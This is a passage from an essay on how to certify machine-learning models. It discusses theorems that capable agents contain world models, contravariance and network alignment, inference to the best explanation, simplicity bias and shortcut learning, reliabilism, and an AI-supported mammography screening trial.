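Richens and colleagues also proved a companion theorem about agents that pursue only goals they must achieve in the next step. Even if such an agent is perfect, its choices put no useful limit on the probabilities. The only guaranteed limit on the error is 1, which holds for any guess at a probability. The agent only needs to pick the action most likely to reach its goal, and that action is the same whether the two options succeed 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10% of the time. Most of the medical and image models discussed so far give a single answer per case and never pursue a sequence of sub-goals, so the main theorem gives no reason to think that they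 contain world models.

Real agents usually fail completely at some goals, which makes δ equal to 1 and the guarantee empty. Richens and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by training agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals of every depth. The estimates were still accurate on average, and the average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

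The pneumonia case shows how varied goals can expose a bad rule. Suppose an agent had to bet on how asthmatics would fare both in intensive care and at home. If it followed the rule that asthma lowers risk, it would lose the bets about patients at home, so a competent agent would need a separate estimate for each kind of care. But a hospital could confirm this competence only by sending asthmatics home, or by using a simulation that already had the right probabilities. The theorem assumes competence at a wide range of goals, which may be as hard for a tester to establish as the strategy itself.

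### Agents that gamble, forget or see only part of the world

Many agents choose partly at random, don't see everything and do well only on average. Several theorems from 2026 cover such agents.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the assumption that the agent never chooses at random, but requires δ to be below 0.5. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two bets would win at least half as often as the best agent, and its choices would give no information about P.

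For agents that don't choose at random, Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The experimenter could ask an agent to bet either on three successes in a row or on one failure in a single try. Three successes are more likely only if P is above about 0.68, so a perfect agent's choice shows whether P is above or below that value. Changing the length of the run changes the threshold.

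Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the environment, but the assumptions are strange. The goals still refer to the environment's real states, so an agent may achieve one without receiving any sign that it has. There is also no time limit, so the agent can complete its tries by wandering at random, and only its opening bet requires knowledge. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, even a perfect agent would need no model of the states in an environment where every state looks the same.

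Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, assume instead that the experimenter can reset the environment and put the agent back in the same situation. They show that an agent optimal on a rich enough set of goals must contain a model that predicts its observations.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) no longer requires the agent to be competent at every goal. The agent only needs to do well on average over a chosen set of bets, and it may choose at random. Suppose one side of each bet wins at least 75% of the time. If the agent's chance of winning is on average 5% below the best possible, it can choose the wrong side at most 7.5% of the time.

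Simple bets reveal less when the agent sees only part of the environment. Nayebi proves that even a perfect agent's bets may not reveal an event's probability, because the agent should bet on the event whether that probability is 60% or 90%. The solution is to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. If a perfect agent prefers the event to a lottery with a 70% chance of winning, but not to one with an 80% chance, the event's probability is between 70% and 80%.

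Even perfect success at these bets would also leave some things unknown. An agent might have exactly the right death rates for asthmatics at home and in intensive care, but Nayebi shows that those rates don't in general determine whether a particular patient who died at home would have survived in intensive care.

Nayebi's theorems apply to memory too. Suppose two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, each with good odds. An agent whose memory is the same after both will bet the same way, and will often be wrong after one of them. An agent that does well enough on average must therefore have a different memory after each history.

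*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that work in several environments without being told which one they are in. If two environments require different actions at the same point, a nearly optimal agent's memory must differ between them. The paper tests this in a small maze where a corridor led to a fork, and in some episodes the controls for up and down were swapped. An agent could discover the swap only by trying one of the arms.

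An agent without memory reached the correct end 19% of the time, below the 50% expected from picking an arm at random, because it often lingered at the fork or turned back. Agents with memory and no label succeeded 75–88% of the time. Yamin and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to detect the swap from the agents' internal values. The classifier did no better than chance when the agents first reached the fork. After they had tried an arm and come back, it was right 97–100% of the time for agents with memory and still 50% for the agent without. Getting from such a memory to a model of what each action does requires the further assumption that the memory also contains enough to predict how well the agent could do at extra one-step goals.

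### Containing a world model and using it

These theorems show that certain information must be somewhere in a competent agent, but they don't show how the agent uses it. The experimenter in Richens and colleagues' theorem sees only the agent's choices, so two agents that always make the same choices yield the same world model, even if they work in completely different ways. The theorem therefore can't identify an agent's mechanism when even its complete behaviour leaves that mechanism undetermined. In the two-cue example, it couldn't distinguish the copying model from the roundabout one.

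A lookup machine like Block's could pass the experimenter's test. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. If the experimenter asks about 50 bets for each combination, a table of 100,000 opening moves could contain every correct answer. The experimenter could derive an accurate world model from this table, although the machine only looks up entries.

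An agent that is competent at every goal can't rely on such a table, because the table would be too large. By Cifuentes's formula, this environment has more than 2^10,000 goals of depth 50, even counting only those with two alternatives. The agent must therefore work out its answers, but it might do so with a large collection of rules of thumb and never simulate the consequences of its actions. Similarly, a network can predict planets' orbits accurately without calculating the force of gravity.

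Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They claim only that a world model is "encoded in the agent's policy, not its specific use", where a *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. They add that the policy depends on the network's internal values, so the information must be in those values too. This gives researchers a reason to look for a world model inside a capable agent, but doesn't show whether the agent plans with it. Planning might be the simplest explanation of the agent's success, but that would be a separate argument.

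### Why harder tasks might have fewer solutions

Other optimists make a bolder claim about internal structure. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, picture every possible setting of a network's connections as a point in a landscape, where the height of each point is the network's performance on a task. If the landscape has one peak, all the good networks resemble the best one, so we can infer a lot about a network from its success. If it has many peaks far apart, which one a network reaches is largely an accident.

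Their principle of *contravariance* holds that, for networks of a given size, harder tasks have fewer solutions, and those solutions are more alike. In the two-cue example, each extra case halved the number of functions that fit. The limit on size matters because a larger network has room for extra steps that cancel out.

Cao and Yamins's main evidence comes from vision. Researchers had trained networks to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, without using any data from brains. They found that weighted sums of the networks' internal values predicted how neurons in monkeys' visual areas responded to new pictures. Middle layers matched intermediate visual areas, and later layers matched higher ones. Untrained networks, shallower networks, and idealized models that were given the correct category instead of computing it from the pictures all predicted the responses less well.

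Cao and Yamins argue that this match would be a miracle if the task hadn't pushed networks and brains towards similar solutions. They admit that philosophers still dispute arguments of this form. They also acknowledge that evolution faces constraints engineers don't, some features of brains may be accidents, and networks and primates still perform differently in detail. The evidence therefore supports a broad resemblance, but still allows many differences that would matter to someone checking a model's reasons.

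### When networks must match unit by unit

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn the principle into theorems. They compare two networks layer by layer and distinguish two ways layers can match.

Two layers are *weakly aligned* if every value in one is a weighted sum of the values in the other, plus a constant. They are *strongly aligned* if each unit in one layer matches a single unit in the other, apart from a change of scale. Suppose one network has a unit for an object's height and a unit for its width, while a second network has a unit for height plus width and a unit for height minus width. The layers are weakly aligned, because adding the second network's values gives twice the height and subtracting them gives twice the width. They aren't strongly aligned, because no unit in one network matches a unit in the other.

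The difference matters because networks usually apply a function to each unit's value separately before passing it on, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The first network then loses information whenever height or width is below average, while the second loses it whenever the sum or the difference is negative. Their outputs bend in different places, and no weighted sum can make the bends line up. So if two networks are weakly aligned both before and after this step, the units it affects must already have matched.

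This argument applies only to units, or *axes*, that are *used*. In networks of this kind, an axis is used if the task's inputs make its value sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and if the next layer gives its output some weight. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by the smallest number of used axes with which any network of the same design could solve it. When two networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers, the share of axes in the earlier layer that match is at least

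(axes the task requires) ÷ (units in the layer)

If a layer has 100 units and the task requires 80 of them, the theorem guarantees that at least 80% of the axes match. If the task requires only 10, the guarantee falls to 10%.

Weak alignment at two layers is a strong assumption that accurate outputs don't establish. Yamins and Nayebi therefore proved further theorems that need alignment only at the final layer. These assume that both networks are *minimal*, which roughly means that no unit in a layer is redundant. If the final layers are weakly aligned, the layers just before them must match unit by unit, and so must each earlier pair, back through the network. Yamins and Nayebi call this *zippering*. The exceptions occupy zero volume in the space of possible networks, much as a line occupies zero area on a page.

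Within its assumptions, this is an answer to the sceptic, because it lets us infer how two networks compute something from what they compute. Like Moore's theorem, it lets us infer structure from behaviour by ruling out redundant parts.

Real networks' outputs agree only approximately, and the mismatch can grow with each layer traced back from the output. If it doubled at each of five layers, it would end up 32 times as large. Yamins and Nayebi prove a version of the theorem that allows for such errors, but they haven't calculated how fast the errors grow in standard designs, so it is unclear how strong the guarantee is for any particular network.

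### Networks with room to spare

Trained networks are rarely minimal, since engineers can often delete many of their connections with little loss of accuracy. Spare units also weaken the guarantee from the theorem that doesn't assume minimality. If the task still requires 80 axes but the layer has 1,000 units, the guaranteed match falls from 80% to 8%. Contravariance would predict Kumar and colleagues' mismatched skull networks if drawing one picture is an easy task for networks of their size.

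Yamins and Nayebi reply that spare connections are not the same as spare axes, since a network can have far more connections than it needs and still use most of the units in each layer. They add that larger language models keep getting better at prediction with more data and computing power, which suggests that much of the extra capacity is useful. This is a reasonable answer to the point about connections, but it doesn't show how many axes a task requires in any given layer. A network that uses nearly all its units could still have a few redundant ones. Yamins and Nayebi suggest measuring how many axes are required by narrowing layers or removing units and retraining.

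Yamins and Nayebi also leave open whether training could favour the exceptions to zippering. These exceptions have zero probability if every setting of the connections is equally likely, but training strongly favours some settings over others. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why it would favour the exceptions, but they haven't proved that it doesn't. Nayebi's work on agents also assumes minimality. Two nearly perfect agents are guaranteed to have equivalent memories only if neither remembers any distinction that its bets don't require.

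### Agreeing on a shortcut

Even a perfect match between two networks wouldn't show that either was right for the right reasons. Ross and colleagues' network for small colour images learned the corner rule after every restart. This showed that the training data and method favoured that rule, but gave no reason to think a user would want it.

Yamins and Nayebi advise neuroscientists to use complex tasks with natural images or sounds, because these are more likely to avoid "spurious too-simple solutions". But a task that is hard for people may be easy for a model, as the chest X-ray questions were for Asadi and colleagues' text-only model. Yamins and Nayebi's own measure of difficulty counts the axes needed by the most economical solution, so a single easy shortcut is enough to make a task easy.

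A match with a brain is better evidence than a match between two networks trained on the same pictures. The monkeys didn't learn to see from the networks' labelled photographs, so a quirk of those photographs is unlikely to explain the resemblance. However, researchers can make this comparison only for tasks that some animal or person already does well, and only when they can record the relevant brain activity.

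Varying the tests may do more to rule out a particular shortcut than making them harder. As Nayebi notes, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make a distinction that its goals never test. The digit classifier's training never required it to tell the square's shade from the digit. If some of the training pictures had random squares, relying on the square would have caused errors, whereas messier handwriting would only have made the square more useful.

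## The view that the best explanation of the behaviour settles it

Several strategies may fit a model's behaviour, even on hard and varied tasks. Defenders of inference to the best explanation think the evidence can still favour one of them.

### How the inference works

Gilbert Harman named this kind of reasoning "inference to the best explanation" in 1965. He described it as concluding that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any other hypothesis (quoted in Information Philosopher, *Inference to the Best Explanation*). Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, points out that evidence sometimes refutes a hypothesis by contradicting it, but deduction seldom settles the matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers agree that people often reason this way in science and everyday life, but they disagree about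 exactly how the inference works and whether it is justified.

Ross and colleagues' digit classifier shows the appeal of this view. The network scored almost perfectly in training, but far worse on test pictures where the grey square's shade was random. The obvious explanation is that it relied mostly on the square. Another explanation that fits both scores is that it used the handwriting in the training pictures and switched to the square for the test pictures, but hardly anyone would believe that.

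Philosophers explain such preferences by *explanatory virtues*, the features that make one explanation better than another that fits the same data. The obvious explanation is simpler, because it needs one rule instead of two rules and a switch. It has more scope if it also accounts for which wrong answers the network gave. It fits what researchers already know, since a shade of grey is easier to learn than handwriting. It is also fruitful, because it suggests new tests, such as changing the square on a picture of a 3 to the shade for a 7.

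### Where the virtues make a difference

The explanatory virtues have to justify the odds we start with, because, as the sceptic points out, testing outputs can't change the odds between copying x1 and the roundabout formula, x2 XOR (x1 XOR x2). If one person starts with odds of 9 to 1 on copying and another starts with even odds, they will both keep those odds however many outputs they see.

Evidence can directly favour explanations with some virtues, such as definiteness. Suppose a model's four outputs all equal x1. The hypothesis that the answer always equals x1 gave those outputs a probability of 1. The vaguer hypothesis that the model computes one of the 16 possible functions of the two cues, all equally likely, gave them a probability of 1/16. Seeing the outputs therefore multiplies the odds on the definite hypothesis over the vague one by 16. An explanation that accounts for many observations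 with a few definite claims can gain support in the same way.

But this can't happen when a rival makes exactly the same predictions. Simplicity can then favour copying over the roundabout formula only through the prior odds, so the argument depends on what justifies setting those odds at 9 to 1.

### The best of a bad lot

Bas van Fraassen objected that the best explanation anyone has thought of may be only the best of a bad lot. In *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (1997), he and his co-authors, including Ladyman and Douven, argue that inferring the truth of the best available explanation would be unjustified even if the best possible explanation were always true. People choose among the explanations they have thought of, so they also need a reason to think the true one is among them.

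Ladyman and colleagues were answering Stathis Psillos, who defends scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least roughly true. Psillos had argued that scientists don't start with an arbitrary collection of hypotheses, because their background knowledge has already ruled out most of the bad ones. That helps only if the background knowledge is sound, and scientists acquired much of it by earlier inferences of the same kind.

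The objection applies to the pneumonia team, who didn't think of chronic lung disease or chest pain as misleading cues. It is weaker when researchers can list every possibility. The two-cue model must compute one of 16 functions, so the right one is certain to be among them. But nobody can list every strategy for computing that function, because a strategy can include any number of steps that cancel each other out.

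### Are the virtues only useful?

Van Fraassen also objects that simplicity and similar virtues are reasons to use a theory, but not to believe it. A simple theory is easier to remember and calculate with even if it is false. Realists reply that these virtues are signs of truth. Samuel Schindler, for example, argues that a theory is likely to be true if it has all five of the standard virtues listed by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness.

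Tulodziecki (2025) argues in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* that even if the realists were right, the virtues often wouldn't break ties between theories. Both sides usually assume that they would, but in a serious scientific dispute every contender has some virtues, and there is no agreed way to weigh, say, a lot of scope against a little simplicity.

Tulodziecki's example is the long twentieth-century dispute about whether continents move. The theory that they move fitted the magnetism of ancient rocks and explained why distant continents had similar fossils, but for decades it had no plausible mechanism. The theory that they don't move fitted several established geological theories and made progress on specialist problems. Both sides could point to coherence and fruitfulness, but they disagreed about which kinds of coherence and fruitfulness mattered.

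Explanations of a medical model could conflict similarly. A doctor might favour the hypothesis that the model tracks how ill patients are, because it coheres with medicine and covers many cases, while an engineer might favour the simpler hypothesis that the model relies on one entry in the record. Telling both to choose the more virtuous explanation wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

Tulodziecki's own position is the *Epistemic Labour View*, which holds that a virtue counts in a theory's favour as a contribution to knowledge only when it helps scientists achieve a goal they are actually pursuing. That goal can be truth, but it can also be understanding, reliability, finding causes or solving a particular puzzle. For example, the theory that fairies cause the tides is simple, and its scope grows if the fairies also cause ocean currents and the weather. But these virtues don't count in its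 favour, because they don't help anyone predict the tides along a complicated coastline.

Tulodziecki argues that in the nineteenth-century debate about cholera, the virtues played much the same role in the false miasma theory, which blamed bad air, as in the germ theory. So the virtues have no general link to truth, and whether they can decide between theories that fit the evidence equally well depends on the case.

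This view only partly helps someone certifying a model. A hypothesis about the model's strategy might help engineers predict errors or plan repairs even if it were false, and Tulodziecki could count that as an achievement. But a user who has forbidden a model to consult a patient's race wants to know whether the model uses it anyway. The simplicity of a hypothesis helps that user only if it is evidence about what is happening in the model.

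### Virtues for explaining neural networks

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) applied the philosophers' lists to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the causal processes inside neural networks. They wanted a systematic way to choose between explanations, partly because two teams had proposed incompatible accounts of how the same network worked.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to meet certain conditions before anyone compares its virtues. It must be about the network itself, refer to real things inside it, be *causal-mechanistic* (it traces a chain of causes step by step) and be *falsifiable* (it makes predictions that could turn out wrong). Among explanations that qualify, the virtues they rank highest are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

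Ayonrinde and Jaburi define fruitfulness as the probability that an explanation assigns to data that weren't available when it was proposed. Simplicity is harder to define. A simpler explanation could be one that posits fewer things, has a shorter description or requires a shorter computer program, and these measures can rank the same explanations differently. They say that finding the right measure for networks is still an open problem.

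The idea that a good explanation is hard to vary comes from the physicist David Deutsch. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give an explanation this score:

log(probability of the data under the explanation) − complexity of the explanation

An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the score. Suppose someone says that the digit classifier reads the square except in picture 17. If stating the exception takes 20 bits and the score uses base-2 logarithms, adding the exception raises the score only if it makes the data more than 2^20 (about a million) times as probable. The score therefore penalizes rescuing an explanation by adding an exception for every failure.

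Ayonrinde and Jaburi also used the framework to assess four methods of explaining networks. They were most impressed by *compact proofs*, which turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee that a network's accuracy is at least a certain level. A better explanation gives a stronger guarantee or a shorter proof. But nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

The framework requires more than behavioural evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as a network from one whose intermediate steps also match the network's. They call only the second kind faithful, so they would reject the roundabout formula as an explanation of the copying model even though it always gives the right output.

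They also describe their virtues as reliable signs of truth and refer readers to Schindler for the defence, so they rely on a general link between virtues and truth that Tulodziecki rejects. But researchers could test the link directly for networks by building some whose workings they know and checking whether simple, hard-to-vary explanations of them are usually correct.

### Measuring a preference for simplicity

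Prior odds about a trained model can rest on evidence about training, because researchers can create thousands of networks and count the functions they compute. They can't do the same with universes to see how often their laws turn out to be simple.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that take seven yes/no inputs and give a yes/no answer. There are 128 possible inputs, and so 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. They set a network's connections at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity, K, by how much a standard compression method could shorten the list of its 128 answers.

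A given simple function came up far more often than a given complex one. The probability of getting a particular function was roughly proportional to 2^−K, where K is its complexity in bits, so a function that took 20 more bits to describe was about a million times less likely. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. The two effects cancelled out, so a random network was about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one, whereas a function picked at random from the full list would almost certainly be complex.

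The team then trained networks on 64 of the inputs until they got every answer right, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly. A learner that picked one of these at random would do no better than guessing on the test. The networks did much better when the function they had to learn was simple.

To check that the preference for simplicity was responsible, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing the networks' initial connections from a wider range. The altered networks could still fit the training data, but made many more mistakes on the test when the correct function was simple. When the correct function was very complex, the original and altered networks both did badly.

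These results include a real case of the Bayesian tie. The training data can't change the odds between two functions that both fit it perfectly, so the odds measured before training should still hold afterwards. The team used those odds to predict how complex the learned functions would be, and the predictions closely matched 1,000 training runs. So training picked functions in roughly the proportions estimated from the random networks.

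*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) notes that philosophers still disagree about what justifies *Occam's razor*, the principle that people should prefer simpler hypotheses. A learner's bias towards simplicity improves its predictions only if the data are also simple, and probably makes them worse if the data are closer to random. But someone asking what a network has learned can prefer simpler hypotheses without settling the dispute or assuming that the world is simple. They only need evidence that this kind of training tends to produce simple functions.

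Mingard and colleagues measured the complexity of functions, though, not of strategies. Copying x1 and the roundabout formula give the same row of answers, so they have the same K, and the measured odds don't distinguish them. The measured bias therefore helps to choose between functions that fit the same finite tests, but not between mechanisms that compute the same function. Direct copying probably arises more often, because the roundabout formula needs parts that cancel exactly, but to confirm this, researchers would have to look inside many trained networks and count how often each mechanism appears.

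The experiment also used very small networks. Mingard and colleagues found similar patterns in larger networks trained to classify handwritten digits and photographs, but couldn't do the full calculation for those networks. They think much of the recent progress in large language models probably comes from other biases, which the training method introduces.

### When the shortcut is simpler

A preference for simple functions can lead a network to the wrong reason. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined pairs of pictures so that a handwritten 0 always appeared with a car and a handwritten 1 with a truck. A network could sort the 50,000 training pictures perfectly by looking only at the digit. It could also do well by looking only at the vehicle, since a standard network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

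The team trained four standard image networks on the joined pictures, and all of them reached 100% accuracy. Swapping the vehicles at random left their outputs essentially unchanged, but when the digits were swapped at random, the networks could no longer tell the classes apart. The networks had not used the vehicles, even though the vehicles alone were almost enough for the task.

Shah and colleagues also tested whether networks would choose a simple cue over more accurate, complex ones. They defined a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between the two classes. One cue needed a single straight line but could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of the others needed six pieces and could give 100%. The networks relied on the simple cue and scored about 95% on new data. When the team removed that cue, networks trained on the same amount of data learned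 the complex cues and scored 100%. Combining several networks did not make them use the complex cues, and neither did training them to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to the inputs.

Inference to the best explanation would work well here. An investigator who knew about the bias and saw a perfect score on the joined pictures would correctly conclude that the network was probably using the digit. But if the user wanted a vehicle detector, the same evidence would show that the network was probably right for the wrong reason. Training doesn't select strategies for agreeing with what experts know, though that agreement may make the intended strategy seem like the best explanation of a high score.

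It is unclear how often the bias is this extreme. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that researchers had demonstrated it on partly artificial datasets, because it is hard to say what counts as a separate feature in ordinary data. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisited the task with digits and vehicles and found networks that do use the vehicles.

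The training method also affects which cues a network learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared two *optimizers*, the procedures that adjust a network's connections during training, on pictures that contained both a digit and a misleading pixel. When the pixel was faint, networks trained with the standard optimizer learned mainly the digit and did better than those trained with a newer optimizer called Muon. When the pixel was bright, the standard optimizer's networks learned mainly the pixel, and Muon's did better because they learned both cues at the same time. An investigator therefore can't assume the same prior odds for every network.

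### How much data it takes to abandon a shortcut

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, worked out when a network should give up a simple cue for a better but more complex one. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training answers in as few bits as possible. The description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule predicts badly. For N training examples, the cost is

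cost of the rule + N × average cost of corrections per example

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs corrections averaging half a bit per example, while the intended rule takes 1,100 bits and needs no corrections. The intended rule gives the shorter total description only when there are more than 2,000 examples.

To test the theory, the team trained networks to say whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue. With little data the networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to the digit's shape. In other experiments, a watermark at the edge of the picture also helped to predict the answer, but a network had to learn many arbitrary patterns to use it. Networks relied on shape when data was limited and used the watermarks only when they had enough. A preference for simplicity can therefore also keep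 a network from relying on a complicated wrong reason, and extra data can remove that protection.

Across versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The theory assumes that a network uses one cue or another, but the real networks shifted gradually and used both for a while. Marty and colleagues expect ordinary tasks, where many cues overlap, to be messier.

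The formula also shows why more data of the same kind wouldn't have fixed the digit classifier. A rule based on the grey square needed no corrections in training, so the intended rule could never score better, however large N became. Shah and colleagues' 95% cue does cause errors, so the complex cues should eventually score better as N grows. Their networks had enough data to learn the complex cues when no simpler cue was available, but perhaps not enough for the extra accuracy to outweigh the extra complexity.

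By Occam's razor, the simplicity of a shortcut is therefore often a reason to believe that a network has learned it, but it may also be a reason to doubt that the shortcut is the right strategy. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that problems such as vision are unlikely to have trivial solutions, because evolution took millions of years to solve them and engineers took decades to make progress on them. If a very simple network does well on such a problem, even on new test data, it is probably using a shortcut.

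The paper uses this idea as a test. Researchers train a deliberately limited network on the same data, and if it succeeds where it should have failed, they suspect that the data contain a shortcut. The success of Asadi and colleagues' text-only model suggested a similar problem with questions about chest X-rays.

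## The view that reliability is all that needs certifying

People who care only about reliability can accept that a model has learned a shortcut and see nothing to repair, as long as the shortcut works everywhere the model will be used. They think that those who demand right reasons confuse how a model reaches its answers with whether anyone should believe them.

### Justified belief without seeing the process

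In 1979 Alvin Goldman proposed *process reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs. People can be justified in believing what they see in good light without knowing how eyes work. Goldman compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next one will probably be good too, whereas a bad machine may make one good cup by luck.

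Reliabilists care where a belief comes from, as Goldman's verdict on Lehrer's superstitious lawyer shows, but they require only that the process producing it be reliable. The believer needn't be able to describe the process or approve of it.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied this theory to computer simulations. A simulation may take so many steps that nobody could check them all, which the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls *epistemic opacity*. If justification required checking every step, nobody could be justified in believing the results of such a simulation. Durán and Formanek answer that the simulation's reliability is enough. Their theory, *computational reliabilism*, is stricter than Goldman's, which requires only that a process be reliable, whether or not anyone knows that it is. Durán and Formanek also want researchers to have reasons to think the simulation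 is reliable.

Durán and Formanek accept four kinds of reason for thinking a model reliable. Researchers can check that a program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. They can build several different models and see whether all of them produce the same result. They can point to a technique's record of successes and failures, or draw on expert judgement, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak by itself. In one of their examples, two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, which is a reason to believe the predicted timing. Each kind of reason needs further support, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where the need for support ends.

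Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and denies that accuracy is enough. His example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained to pick out criminals from about 1,850 identity photographs, with an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original network had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán still considers the original network unreliable because it has no connection with what researchers know about crime. He wants a model to perform well technically, draw on established knowledge of its subject, and produce results that survive debate and testing by other researchers.

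Like Ross and colleagues, Durán wants a model's rules to conform to expert knowledge. But he compares that knowledge with the model's design and results, and doesn't require anyone to find out which rule the trained network follows.

### Accepting a theory without believing all of it

Bas van Fraassen recommends a similar attitude to scientific theories. According to his *constructive empiricism*, which he set out in 1980, science aims for theories that are *empirically adequate*, meaning that everything they imply about observable things is true. Accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate. A physicist can accept and use a theory of electrons without believing that electrons exist. Van Fraassen still considers the theory more than a calculating device. He thinks its claims about electrons are literally true or false, but that scientists don't have to decide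 which.

A hospital could likewise believe a network's predictions about which patients will die, and stay neutral on whether the network recognizes severe illness or the hospital's own habits. This still requires much more than a good test score, because an empirically adequate theory has to be right about every observable fact, including those nobody has checked. The comparison is also imperfect, because engineers can record every internal value of a network, whereas nobody can see an electron. A hospital that stays neutral about the network's strategy therefore needs an argument other than unobservability that the strategy doesn't matter.

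### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London supports this view with examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilize mood for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence that the drugs helped was enough for doctors to prescribe them.

London adds that plausible explanations have led to harmful treatments. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but researchers stopped one trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because the people taking them were getting more lung cancer. London argues that a blanket preference for readable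 models is a "lethal prejudice" if they miss more disease than opaque ones.

His argument supports trials more than test scores. He wants regulators to approve a model only for the specific tasks on which it has been validated, and to require a comparison with existing care before hospitals adopt it. He reads the pneumonia case as a warning against using a model for a decision that its data couldn't support.

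Trials are also necessary because using an accurate model may not make people more accurate. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The model alone scored 92%, but doctors who could consult it scored 76%, only slightly more than the 74% scored by those who couldn't.

### The Swedish mammography trial

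A breast-cancer screening trial published in *The Lancet* in January 2026 comes close to what London wants. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays. In AI-supported screening, an AI system sent low-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

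Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it. The rest were *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening, or within two years. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, and AI reduced the reading workload by 44%.

The detection percentages need careful interpretation. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), radiologists found 338 of 420 cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without. The groups were randomly assigned and almost equal in size, so they should have had about the same number of cancers. But with AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, and only 11 fewer appeared later. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have stayed hidden for at least two years under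 standard screening. Finding them early may have saved lives, but some might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The trial mainly aimed to check that screening with AI didn't miss more cancers. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of that range is below the 20% increase the team had set as its limit, but the range includes 1, so the trial didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

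The trial certifies a way of working in which at least one radiologist read every examination. It covers women who attended screening at four Swedish sites between April 2021 and December 2022, with a median age of about 54. The sites used one type of X-ray machine and one AI system, and the radiologists had moderate to high experience. The trial doesn't certify the AI working alone. It also doesn't show which features of the X-rays the AI used, though a reliabilist would say that the women didn't need to know this.

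*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) extends computational reliabilism to teams like these. It treats *complementarity*, where people and AI do better together than either does alone, as one indicator of a team's reliability. The Swedish trial provides only the comparison with people working alone, because it had no group in which AI read the X-rays alone.

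### How far the reliability reaches

A critic will ask how much can change before such a certificate lapses. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of the AI system Transpara, but version 2.1 has been available since December 2024. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the two versions on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The new version was better overall. It gave the highest risk score to 689 of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 642 for the old version. But among the 200 interval cancers, 24 lost the highest score under the new version and 23 gained it.

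Epistemologists call the underlying difficulty the *generality problem*. A single answer can be the output of Transpara, of Transpara 1.7, and of Transpara 1.7 working with experienced Swedish radiologists. These processes may not be equally reliable, so the reliabilist has to say which one the certificate covers.

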